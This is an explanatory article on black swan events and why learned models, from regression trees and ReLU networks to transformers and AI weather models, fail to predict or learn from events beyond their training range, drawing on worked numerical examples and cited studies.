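# Black swan events and why learned models struggle to update beyond the range they thought plausible

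## What counts as a black swan, and what it means for a model to update

A black swan is a rare event with large consequences that an observer had dismissed as impossible or too unlikely to consider. The financial crisis of 2008 and the attacks of September 11, 2001 are the usual examples. The term comes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, who was thinking of people such as investors, economists and generals. It applies equally to anything that learns from a record of the past, such as a bank's risk formula, a weather model or a neural network (a program whose behavior depends on numerical weights that training adjusts to fit examples). All of these assign probabilities, explicitly or implicitly, to what may come next. The reasons a model gave an event practically zero probability often have little to do with how the model responds after observing it.

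### Taleb's definition

In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book *The Black Swan* (2007, second edition 2010), Taleb gives a black swan event three attributes: it is an outlier, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility; it has an extreme impact; and people explain it afterwards in ways that make it look predictable. The name comes from the European belief, before the discovery of Australia, that all swans were white. A single black bird overturned a rule that millions of sightings had supported. Taleb's interest is in the outsized role of extreme events, rather than in that old logical puzzle about exceptions. He also counts it as a black swan when something highly expected fails to happen.

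Because explaining events after the fact is something people do, the definition for models rests only on rarity and impact. An event is rare if the model gave it a low probability beforehand. A black swan is therefore relative to an observer, as Taleb intended. The September 11 attacks, for example, were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. Taleb calls the search for an "objective Black Swan" the most severe mistake that readers of his book have made.

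Barth and Schreft (2025), in the Federal Reserve working paper *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, object to this. They argue that to call an event rare, one must already consider it possible and assign it some frequency, so "rare" and "unpredictable" are in tension. They reserve the term for unknown unknowns, meaning events that nobody had conceived of, or whose meaning people had misunderstood so badly that the event overturned the common picture of what is possible. This definition is meant to remove the subjectivity, but it probably doesn't, because it still depends on what people collectively believed. COVID-19 shows how much room that leaves for disagreement. Barth and Schreft class the pandemic as a black swan, some of the writers they cite called it gray, and Taleb called it white, meaning an event of great impact that was certain to come. This is awkward for designing financial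 policy but matters less for studying models, because one can usually compute the probability a given model assigned to a given event.

A gray swan is an event that people know to be possible but that is absent from the record or from a model's training data. Hakim and Agrawal (2026) simulate such events in *Gray Swan Factory*. They started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and used a weather model that let them calculate how each small change in the starting conditions would alter the later storm. They adjusted those conditions step by step toward a chosen outcome and found small changes that sent the storm along a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into the US East Coast in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Four other Atlantic hurricanes yielded similar results. Such storms are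 missing from the observations, so a model trained only on observations would have had no examples of them.

Barth and Schreft use "gray swan" more loosely, for large events of a known kind whose probability nobody can determine, including kinds that have already occurred, such as the 2003 SARS outbreak. They also point out that once a black swan has happened, other events of the same kind become gray swans. After 2001, for example, nobody could call an attack with hijacked airliners inconceivable.

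### Thin and heavy tails

Whether an extreme observation is a black swan for a statistical model often depends on the tail shape chosen for the model's distribution. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has thin tails, in which probability falls very quickly with distance from the center. Student's t distribution looks similar near the center but has heavy tails, in which probability falls slowly enough that very large values still matter. Its tails are heavy when a parameter called the degrees of freedom is small, and the distribution approaches the normal as that parameter grows.

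For a fair comparison, one should measure each deviation in the distribution's own standard deviations. A t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has variance 3/(3 − 2) = 3, and after rescaling, the probability of a value more than x standard deviations above the mean is

(1/π) × [arctan(1/x) − x/(1 + x²)].

Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, worked out the corresponding odds for the normal distribution ("sigma" is the usual symbol for a standard deviation). Side by side:

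| Deviation above the mean | Normal distribution | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 1 in 44 | 1 in 49 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1 in 741 | 1 in 144 |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 617 |
| 10 standard deviations | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ | 1 in 4,769 |

At 250 trading days a year, a daily loss of 5 standard deviations should occur about once in 14,000 years under the normal distribution and once in two and a half years under the t distribution. A loss of 10 standard deviations should occur about once in 5 × 10²⁰ years under the normal and once in 19 years under the t. The two distributions nearly agree at 2 standard deviations, so anyone who checked a model only by counting moderately bad days could easily pick the wrong one.

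The gap arises because the t distribution follows a power law far from the center. The probability of exceeding x is roughly C·x^(−α), where C is a constant and α, the tail exponent, equals the degrees of freedom. Doubling a large x therefore divides the probability by about 2^α, however large x already is. Here that factor is 8 in the limit. Going from 5 to 10 standard deviations divides the probability by 7.7, compared with about 4 × 10¹⁶ for the normal distribution. Heavy tails also connect how rare an event is to how large its effect is. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) places the boundary for this behavior at subexponential distributions, for which the probability that the sum of two independent draws exceeds x approaches twice the probability that one draw does as x grows. This means that when the total is very large, a single draw almost always accounts for nearly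 all of it.

Standard deviations are an imperfect measure of how extreme an event is, because a heavier tail also inflates the standard deviation. John D. Cook's blog post *50 sigma events for t distributions* plots the probability of a 50-standard-deviation event against the t distribution's degrees of freedom. The probability peaks near 2.25 degrees of freedom and falls on both sides.

The best-known public example of such numbers came in August 2007, when Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row." Dowd and colleagues calculated that, under a normal distribution, one such day should occur every 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years. They dismissed the objection that real losses have heavy tails, arguing that moving the decimal point a hundred places would make no practical difference. But a heavy tail does make a practical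 difference for a single day. Under a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a 25-standard-deviation day has a probability of about 1 in 74,000, or once in three centuries of trading. Two consecutive days would have a probability of about 1 in 5 billion if the days were independent, so a heavy tail alone does not explain the moves Viniar described. Either the standard deviation in Goldman's model was far too small, or the days were not independent, or the market had passed a change-point, a moment when the process producing the data changes and stays changed.

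In some of Taleb's examples, a heavy-tailed model is enough to account for the event. The fall of the British pound after the Brexit referendum and the jump in jobless claims in March 2020 are extremely improbable under a bell curve but fit a power law, and the earlier jobless claims data already followed one. He concedes that the tail exponent is hard to estimate because extreme events are rare. Even so, jumps that were black swans under the bell curve were unpleasant but ordinary events under the power law.

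### When the inputs change, and when they leave the range

Many models predict an outcome y from inputs x. The joint distribution of x and y is the product of P(x), which describes how often each input occurs, and P(y|x), which describes how the outcome depends on the input. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on, can affect either factor. Suppose a model predicts a city's electricity demand from the temperature, and its training data cover days between −5 and 35 °C. A summer with many more days at 33 °C changes P(x) but not P(y|x), which is called covariate shift. If households buy air conditioners, demand on a 30 °C day is higher than it used to be, and this change in P(y|x) is called conditional shift, or concept shift.

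*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines each kind of shift strictly, as a change in either the inputs or the relation while the other stays fixed. In real data, both usually change together. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark for predicting exchanges between ecosystems and the atmosphere, measures them separately on the same data. To measure the shift in inputs, it trains a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs; the better the classifier does, the larger the shift. To measure the change in the relation, it reweights the test errors so that the mix of test inputs matches the training mix, then compares the result with the model's error on held-out training data. If the error is still much higher, this indicates that the relation itself has changed.

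A temperature of 45 °C lies outside the training range, the region of inputs and outcomes that the data covered, and predicting there is extrapolation. This resembles covariate shift, because the inputs have changed, but the usual remedy no longer works. That remedy weights each training example by P_new(x)/P_train(x), so that inputs that are now common count for more. At 45 °C the denominator is zero, and there is no example to weight. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) argues that reweighting methods in general require the new inputs to fall inside the old range, and that beyond it the problem has no determinate answer without further assumptions about how the two regions relate.

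One also cannot say that the relation has changed at 45 °C, because the training data determine P(y|x) only where they have inputs, so there is no old relation at that temperature to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the size of the change becomes ill-defined once the new inputs leave the region covered by the training data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) concludes that no method that learns only from the original data can guarantee that its stated error ranges will hold outside that region, so any guarantee has to come from another source, such as physics. A model's outputs there depend on the assumptions its designers built into it.

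Conditional shift is harder to detect from the inputs alone. An input check can flag a thermometer reading of 45 °C, but it can't detect new air conditioners on an ordinary 30 °C day. A black swan may also come with unremarkable inputs and an outcome outside the model's support, the set of outcomes to which the model gives more than zero probability.

### Three levels of updating

A model can be updated in three ways, which differ greatly in how much error they can correct. The shallowest update changes only the model's current estimate or context and leaves its parameters, the numbers fitted to data, unchanged. For example, a weather model starts its next forecast from this morning's observations, or a language model, which generates text by predicting what comes next, takes in a news report that a user pastes into the conversation. A deeper update changes the parameters by fitting the model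 again or continuing its training. The deepest update changes the set of hypotheses, meaning the kinds of explanation the model can represent at all.

The level at which a model updates matters, as a small example shows. A model treats daily returns as normal with mean zero, and fitting it to 1,000 days gives a standard deviation of 1. The market then falls by 10 in a day. If the model keeps a running estimate of current volatility, that estimate jumps and tomorrow's forecast range widens, but the effect fades as calm days follow. Refitting the parameter raises the long-run standard deviation from 1 to about 1.05, which changes the odds of a repeat from 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ to about 1 in 1.4 × 10²¹. This update is correct under the model's assumptions and raises the estimated probability roughly a hundredfold, but the probability is still effectively zero. Replacing the normal distribution with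 a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom makes the odds one in four or five thousand, a risk that a bank can plan for.

Barth and Schreft make much the same distinction for institutions. People update the parameters of their existing models after a gray swan, but rebuild the models or construct new ones after a black swan. Their example is the insurer AIG, which before 2008 sold credit default swaps (contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults) on mortgage securities. Sellers of these contracts assumed that house prices could not fall in many US states at once. A better estimate of the default rate in any one state would not have helped, because the mistake was treating the states as separate risks.

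Many models make shallow updates unaided, but deeper updates require engineers to retrain the model and someone to think of a new hypothesis. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, shifts probability among the hypotheses a model already contains and cannot raise the probability of one that started at zero.

### Missing an event and failing to learn from it

A model fails to predict an event when it gives the event a negligible probability beforehand. It fails to learn from the event when, after observing it, the model gives worse probabilities for later events than the observation allowed. The normal model above fails in both ways, while a model that missed the same fall but then adopted a heavy tail fails only in the first. A failure to predict may be nobody's fault if the earlier data held no trace of the event, but this doesn't excuse a failure to learn, because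 by then the data include the event.

Failing to learn is also different from changing a forecast too little. Some extreme observations are oddballs, which carry no information about later ones. If a broken sensor reports a temperature of 90 °C, for example, the forecast should stay where it was. It is also possible to learn a lot from an event, but too narrowly. Taleb cites the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along the previous German invasion route after the First World War, and which Hitler's army went around. The French had updated their beliefs about the route but not about the possibility of being surprised again. People revise their beliefs quickly in some settings and badly in others, so human performance is not a fixed standard for judging a model.

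### How the subject entered machine learning safety

The term reached AI safety research through several routes. The most explicit early one was *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda that put black swans under robustness, the ability of a system to keep working in unusual or hostile conditions. Its opening case was the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, set off a feedback loop and erased about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. It also gave the everyday example of a stop sign, which a self-driving car may encounter tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt, or upside down in a traffic officer's hand.

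Hendrycks and colleagues argued that models should be more robust to black swans than people are, because even groups of people had great difficulty coping with the 2008 crisis and with COVID-19. They asked for benchmarks with extreme and novel shifts, including simulated ones. Work of that kind now exists. *FLUXtrapolation* tests models on several kinds of extrapolation, and Hakim and Agrawal propose using their altered hurricanes as synthetic training data.

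They also asked for models that adapt quickly to what they encounter in use, because nobody can anticipate everything during training. They noted that such models need a defense against poisoned data, meaning false examples supplied by an attacker. If a model revises readily after one astonishing observation, a single forged observation can mislead it.

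## What trained models predict when inputs leave the training range

A fitted model returns a prediction for almost any input, even one far outside its training range. A prediction that far out depends mostly on the model's form, so one can often work it out in advance. To compare the main kinds of model, suppose that y = x², the training inputs are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, and the next input is x = 3. The true value is 9, but no training outcome exceeds 1.

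| Model | Prediction at x = 3 | Farther out |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.33 | Same line, here flat |
| Regression tree whose last group runs from 0.9 to 1 | 0.90 | Constant |
| Random forest | At most 1 | Constant |
| Gaussian process with a common kernel, three training points | About 0, standard deviation 1 | Stays at its starting assumption |
| ReLU neural network | About 5 | Straight line |
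| Quadratic regression | 9 | Follows the parabola |

The straight line is flat because the curve falls on the left as much as it rises on the right. The line's height is 1/3, the average of x² over the range. Given enough data, all the other models can match the curve closely between −1 and 1, so a test on held-out data from that range can't distinguish them. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) shows the same thing for a cubic curve with training inputs from −2 to 2. Its neural network fits the training data almost perfectly but departs from the curve outside that range, while its forest goes flat there.

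### Trees and forests stay within past outcomes

A regression tree sorts inputs into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether x is above 0.9, and predicts the average training outcome in each group. Every answer is the same for x = 3 as for x = 1, so both inputs land in the last group. If that group runs from 0.9 to 1, the prediction is the average of x² there, about 0.90, even at x = 3,000. A random forest averages many trees, so its predictions can't exceed the largest training outcome either. Boosted trees, such as XGBoost, add up the predictions of many small trees. The sum can in principle slightly exceed the largest training outcome, but it is also constant beyond the last split.

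A random forest fitted to a century of floods can't forecast a flood higher than the record, however much rain falls. Refitting it after a record flood only raises that limit to the new record.

In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well models predict answers above the training range. They turned 114 math problems into tables in which each row lists the problem's quantities and the exact answer, computed by a program. They sorted the rows by answer, trained models on the lower 80% and tested them on the top 20%. With 102 training rows, about 96% of the test answers for the grade-school problems were larger than any in training, although most of the inputs were within their training ranges.

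On these problems, four kinds of tree ensemble gave the right whole number at most 0.2% of the time, compared with about 5% on randomly chosen rows. Their typical R² was between −3.4 and −5.2, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is the score for always guessing the average test answer. Always guessing the largest training answer scored −1.7. The trees did worse because their last group averages that answer with smaller ones.

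### ReLU networks continue in a straight line

Many neural networks consist of units that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace negative results with zero, an operation known as ReLU. Each unit's output has two straight pieces joined at a kink, so the whole network's output has a finite number of straight pieces. As an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, it eventually passes the last kink, and beyond it the network's output changes linearly.

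*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that for very wide two-layer networks, the slope of the predictions along any ray from the origin approaches a constant at a rate proportional to one over the distance. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training data always had an R² above 0.99.

The slope of x² at x = 1 is 2, so a network that continues the trend at the edge predicts 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. A real network's prediction would differ somewhat because its last piece approximates a stretch of the curve. If that piece runs from 0.8 to 1, its slope is 1.8 and the prediction is 4.6. The error grows with distance. At x = 10, the line with slope 2 gives 19 instead of 100.

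Xu and colleagues confirmed that such networks fail on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. The networks extrapolated linear functions well if the training data covered every direction from the origin. The error was much larger when one input had been constant during training, or when some inputs had always been negative. Replacing ReLU with squaring let a two-layer network extrapolate quadratics, but a four-layer one failed because stacking squares produces higher powers. A network can therefore predict 9 in the example if someone builds in the right kind of curve, but it doesn't learn that curve from ordinary training on inputs between −1 and 1.

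Many networks now contain layer normalization, which rescales the values in a layer to a fixed average and spread. If an input grows tenfold, the rescaling largely cancels the growth. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks, a single layer normalization anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every input. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. The paper also reports experiments with small networks fitted to a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Beyond the training data, the networks without layer normalization continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with it soon leveled off.

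Leveling off would be a mistake for the parabola, but it can help on other data. Ziomek and colleagues trained models on proteins with a small surface area, then used them to predict a structural measurement for larger ones. Networks with layer normalization had an R² of 0.50 on the large proteins, compared with 0.31 for a plain network and 0.27 for XGBoost, although all of them scored about 0.6 within the training range. The plain network made more extreme predictions, which were often wrong. Ziomek and colleagues don't claim that normalization solves extrapolation, since some trends do continue beyond the training range.

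### Gaussian processes return to their starting assumption

The proof by Ziomek and colleagues relies on a known equivalence: on average, a very wide trained network makes the same predictions as a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves, in which a function called the kernel, k(x, x′), sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. If the curve's average before any data (the prior mean) is zero, the prediction at a new input x* is

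k(x*, X) K⁻¹ y,

where X and y are the training inputs and outcomes and K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. The prediction is thus a weighted sum of the kernel values that link the new input to the old ones. The kernel that corresponds to a plain ReLU network grows with the size of the inputs, and the prediction grows with it. The kernels that people usually choose for Gaussian processes shrink with distance instead. One of the most common is the RBF kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly the link fades.

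If ℓ = 0.5, the prior standard deviation is 1, and there are three noise-free training points at −1, 0 and 1, then the kernel value between x = 3 and the nearest training point is e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. The prediction at x = 3 is also about 0.0003, and its standard deviation returns to the prior value of 1. With more training points and little noise, the curve follows the parabola a bit farther before it turns back toward zero.

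The wide uncertainty is a useful warning because the standard deviation is close to zero near the data, but its width comes entirely from the prior. An outcome of 9 is nine standard deviations away, which has a probability of roughly 1 in 10¹⁹ under a normal distribution. That makes it a black swan for this model, even though the model's uncertainty is at its maximum. A model with a quadratic kernel would have predicted exactly 9.

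Neural networks have no such built-in measure of uncertainty. A common substitute is the disagreement among several separately trained networks. But *Handling Black Swan Events in Deep Learning with Diversely Extrapolated Neural Networks* (2020) points out that these networks can agree outside the training data, which makes the measured uncertainty too low.

### Classifiers can become more confident with distance

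A neural network classifier usually computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^score for each class by the sum of e^score over all classes. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. In a ReLU network, these differences become linear far from the data, so they generally grow without limit, and the probability of the leading class approaches 1. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for almost every direction, on the mild condition that no two classes have scores with identical slopes.

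Suppose a network is trained to classify whether x² is above 0.25, and for positive x the difference between its two scores is 6x − 3. Its confidence is 95% at x = 1 and 99.99997% at x = 3, which is outside the training range. The answer at x = 3 is correct, but the training labels would have been the same if the class had been "x² between 0.25 and 4". The network would then have been wrong at x = 3 with the same confidence.

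Hein and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The typical factor ranged from 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits to 28 for one of house numbers. Most of the resulting images had invalid pixel values, so they also clipped the images back into the valid range. At least 98.7% of the clipped images still received more than 95% confidence.

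Training on noise images with a penalty for high confidence reduced that share to between 0% and 3.4% on three of the four datasets, but only to 50% on the house-number dataset. It also couldn't prevent high confidence even farther from the training data. Hein and colleagues concluded that the problem lies in the architecture and that adjusting the probabilities afterwards can't remove it. They also proved that radial basis function (RBF) networks give every class nearly equal probability far from the data.

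### Predictions on unfamiliar images drift toward the average

Ordinary unfamiliar images affect confidence less. Hein and colleagues trained a classifier on images of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence fell from 95% on its own test images to 80% on photographs of house numbers, which is still far too high for pictures that contain none of its classes.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argued in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that such falls are part of a general pattern. As images or texts become less like the training data, predictions tend to approach the best constant guess, the one that would do best in training if the network ignored its input. For squared error, that is the average training outcome, which is 1/3 in the y = x² example. The finding concerns inputs with very many dimensions, so a network with a single input need not show this drift.

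Kang and colleagues tested image and text networks across eight datasets and three training objectives. The test inputs included noisy and rotated images as well as natural changes, such as sketches in place of photographs. For each set of test inputs, they measured how easily a small classifier could distinguish it from the training data and how far the network's predictions were from the best constant guess. The easier a set was to distinguish, the closer the predictions were to that guess. Images altered to mislead the network were an exception, and Kang and colleagues said they couldn't yet specify when the pattern would hold.

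One explanation is that a trained network's weights amplify a limited set of patterns that were common in training. An unfamiliar image contains less of those patterns, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are constants the network adds at each layer. In the networks studied, the biases alone produced roughly the average answer.

This is compatible with the results on overconfidence because the two studies moved away from the training data in different ways. Multiplying an image by ten amplifies any familiar patterns in it, while turning a photograph into a sketch weakens them. Ziomek and colleagues add that for inputs with very many dimensions, the kernel of a ReLU network is nearly constant until the inputs become quite large.

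Drift toward the average is a serious weakness in disaster forecasting, because the forecast becomes more ordinary as the situation becomes stranger. In other uses, a model can be designed so that the drift leads to a safe choice. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten classes, the best constant guess is −3.5 for each label and 0 for declining. As the images became noisier, the network's predictions moved toward these values and it declined more often, while an ordinary classifier almost never declined.

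### What pretrained transformers add

Most of these results come from networks trained for one task. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, can also learn a new task from examples in the prompt, without changing their weights. This in-context learning raises the hope that a large pretrained model could recognize the rule behind the examples and apply it however far an input lies outside the training range.

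In tests by Cheng and colleagues, TabPFN v2.5, a transformer pretrained to make predictions from small tables, followed the trend beyond the training range, with a typical R² of 0.76. But the share of answers to grade-school problems it got exactly right fell from 39.5% on random rows to 7.8% on the largest ones. Increasing the table from 128 to 2,048 rows raised that share by 22.5 percentage points on random rows but by only 0.4 on the largest ones.

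GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, got 39.2% of the largest answers right from examples in its prompt. It solved about a third of the tables completely and got nothing right in most of the others. Its prompts also included the column names and the original problem's number, which may have helped it guess the formula. A program that searches for formulas built from basic arithmetic got 76.1% using only the numbers. The training rows therefore usually contained enough information to find the rule, but the other methods lacked a tendency to look for one. On tables made from competition problems, no method exceeded 19%.

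Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) report an experiment close to the y = x² example in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, the closest of the studies here. They trained transformers to continue polynomials from examples in the prompt, with all inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1. Predictions were nearly perfect within that range. For straight lines, the mean squared error rose from 0.000009 to 0.62 when the coefficients could be three times as large, and to 27 when they could be ten times as large. Ordinary least squares remained exact when given the same examples.

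As the inputs grew, the predictions leveled off at fixed values, regardless of what the examples in the prompt implied. Naim and colleagues traced the limit to the normalization step just before the output. A quadratic with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1 never exceeds 3 in size, so an answer of 9 would also have been larger than anything the model had to produce in training. But rescaling the outcomes in each prompt didn't fix the failure, and neither did training a model without the final normalization. A second cause was that the model's attention narrowed to a few examples when the inputs or coefficients were unfamiliar.

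These were small transformers trained from scratch, so the results may not hold for large language models. Broader pretraining can also help. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), transformers trained on linear functions from a narrow range of directions failed on other directions, but those trained on a range wider than about 120 degrees could handle directions outside that range. The new functions differed from the training functions in direction but not in size, so they were an easier kind of novelty than a record-breaking value.

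Extreme examples in a prompt can harm a model's predictions. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) describes a test on inputs between −π and π. When the researchers added ten examples from outside that range to the usual twenty, predictions inside the range became much worse. The added examples were correct and followed the same rule, so the model failed to learn from extreme data.

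### Clipping and scaling can erase an extreme

Data are usually prepared before they reach a model, and this can remove extreme values. A common step is min-max scaling, which replaces x with (x − min)/(max − min), using the smallest and largest values in the training data. With a training range of −1 to 1, an input of 1 stays 1 and an input of 3 becomes 2. Quadratic regression on the scaled values still predicts 9 at x = 3. But if the software then clips the scaled values to the interval from 0 to 1, an input of 3 also becomes 1, and every model in the table, including the quadratic one, predicts the same value at x = 3 as at x = 1.

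Recomputing the minimum and maximum on new data creates a different problem, because a single extreme value can spoil the predictions for ordinary inputs as well. If the new batch runs from −1 to 3, an input of 3 becomes 1, and an input of 1 becomes 0.5, the scaled value that used to represent x = 0. A quadratic model fitted on the old scale then predicts 1 instead of 9 for the input of 3, and 0 instead of 1 for the input of 1.

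Buriticá and Engelke (2024) note in *Progression* that modelers of insurance losses and fire risk often deliberately hold predictions constant above the largest training observation, or leave out test points beyond it. If they leave those points out, the model's published accuracy doesn't cover such cases.

Clipping can also be used to focus on values beyond the past range. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) scores weather forecasts by clipping from below, replacing every temperature under the old record with the record itself so that only the part above it counts. In its example, the record is 40 °C and the forecast is centered on 41 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, so 16% of the probability moves up to the record and the rest stays in place. Clipping from above would move the other 84% down to the record and leave no chance of a new one.

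If the cleaning step also clips outcomes, it prevents the model from learning about extreme events as well as predicting them. When an outcome of 9 is stored as 1, later versions of the model train on the 1. An alarm for unusual inputs also fails if it runs after clipping, so engineers should run it on the raw values and keep those values for retraining.

### Extrapolation requires an assumption

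The data don't determine how a relation continues outside their range, so every model in the table relies on an assumption about it. Tree ensembles implicitly assume that the relation goes flat. Recent theoretical work tries to make the assumption explicit and derive its consequences.

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, assume that the function is no more extreme outside the data than inside, in the sense that its derivative of a chosen order stays within the limits observed in the data. This gives a lower and an upper bound at every new input. For x², the first derivative runs from −2 to 2 between −1 and 1. Going from x = 1 to x = 3 can therefore change the value by at most 4 in either direction, and the bounds are −3 and 5. They miss the true value of 9, because the slope rises to 6 at x = 3 and the assumption is false. The second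 derivative is 2 everywhere, so applying the assumption to it gives

1 + 2 × 2 + ½ × 2 × 2² = 9

for both bounds. The data can't show which of the two assumptions will hold at x = 3. And a black swan may well be a case where the world turns out to be more extreme than the record, which is what this approach rules out.

Shen and Meinshausen assume that noise shifts the input before the function g acts on it, so y = g(x + noise), instead of shifting the outcome as in the usual model, y = g(x) + noise. If the training inputs end at x = 1, an observation there with a noise of 0.5 gives the value of g at 1.5, so the data contain some information about g beyond the training range. Their method extracts this information by fitting the whole distribution of outcomes at each input instead of only the average.

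More noise helps here because it reaches farther beyond the training range. But if the noise never exceeds 0.5, the data give no information about g at x = 3. The guarantee also requires g to keep rising or keep falling, but x² falls and then rises between −1 and 1. When the noise assumption fails in the quadratic models analyzed, the method falls back to a straight line, which at least avoids arbitrarily large errors.

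Buriticá and Engelke first transform x and y so that both follow the same distribution. To extend each variable's distribution past its largest observation, they use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the tails of distributions. They then assume that the typical transformed y is close to a linear function of the transformed x in the tail. If y always rises with x and there is no noise, the two transformed values are identical, because the largest x goes with the largest y, and so on down the ranks. In that case, the only difficulty is estimating how the tails of x and y continue.

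Under these conditions, the relative error shrinks as the sample grows, even for inputs some way beyond the largest observed. The method suits a gray swan such as a record flood produced by the same river and rainfall patterns as past floods. It offers no guarantee if a dam upstream has changed how the river responds to rain.

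## Weather forecasts beyond the historical record

Weather forecasting offers some of the most detailed tests of how trained models handle events beyond their training range, because new local records are set every year and physics-based forecasts of the same days are available for comparison. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather in which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) combines observations with a physics-based model. FourCastNet, for example, is a neural network that uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state six hours later. It forecasts several days ahead by using each prediction as the next input. Physics-based models instead solve the equations of atmospheric motion, which still apply when the weather breaks records.

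An experiment with tropical cyclones and a large study of weather records both found that AI models underestimate unprecedented events. Three later studies, from October 2026, found that newer AI models outperformed ECMWF's physics-based system in forecasting cyclone tracks and record temperatures. The apparent conflict is partly about statistics and partly about what counts as unprecedented.

### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

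In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created gray swans by deleting storms from FourCastNet's 1979–2015 training data. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its center, which is lower in stronger storms. One training set left out every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-category hurricane scale. A control set left out a random quarter of the data but kept every strong cyclone. Two more sets each left out the strong cyclones from a single ocean.

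Including the complete data, there were five training sets. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each, starting from different random weights. They tested all 25 networks on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

| Training data | Forecasts for Category 5 cyclones |
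|---|---|
| Complete | Strengthen, though somewhat too little |
| Random quarter removed, strong cyclones kept | About the same as with complete data |
| Strong cyclones removed everywhere | Stall at about 980 hPa, or weaken from the start |
| Strong cyclones removed in one ocean, tested there | Strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour within a day. In nearly all forecasts from the networks trained on data that included strong cyclones, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa, but about a day late. In every forecast from the networks trained without those cyclones, Lee weakened at first, then slowly strengthened, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. These forecasts showed a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in them indicated an error.

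Across the 20 storms, the error depended on when the forecast started. If it started a day before the storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong cyclones had some skill for the first day, but the strengthening they predicted slowed sharply near that limit. If it started a day after, the extreme storm was already in the input, but the networks still forecast that it would weaken back toward the pressures in their training data.

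Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. The networks trained without strong cyclones were as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather, and Category 1 and 2 storms, and they predicted the tracks of the Category 5 storms about equally well. A lack of physical consistency does not explain the failure either. In a real cyclone, the pressure force toward the center approximately balances the forces created by the wind's motion. Within about 200 kilometers of the center, forecasts from the networks trained on complete data violated this balance about as badly as forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones.

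The model trained without strong cyclones had the same architecture and amount of training data as the control, so the missing cyclones explain why its forecasts stalled near 980 hPa while the control's fell below 970. FourCastNet can therefore represent a Category 5 storm if its training data contain comparable ones. But the experiment added or removed decades of strong cyclones at once, so it doesn't show how many storms a network needs, or whether retraining on a single new one would help.

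### Learning from similar events in other regions

The networks trained without strong cyclones from one ocean did much better. They forecast strengthening for every test storm in that ocean. For 3 of the 13 test storms in the Western Pacific, they performed about as well as the networks trained on all the data. Sun and colleagues found this surprising, because the inputs implicitly reveal location, and a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean. The remaining shortfall may simply be because these networks trained on fewer strong storms.

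The similarity has to be in how the storms work. The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many midlatitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa, some as low as those of Category 5 cyclones, but these didn't help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat of condensing water and have their strongest winds near the center, while midlatitude storms get theirs from temperature contrasts between air masses and often have light winds where pressure is low. Checking each pressure reading in a strong tropical cyclone against the global training range would therefore have flagged nothing, even though the storm as a whole was unlike anything in the data.

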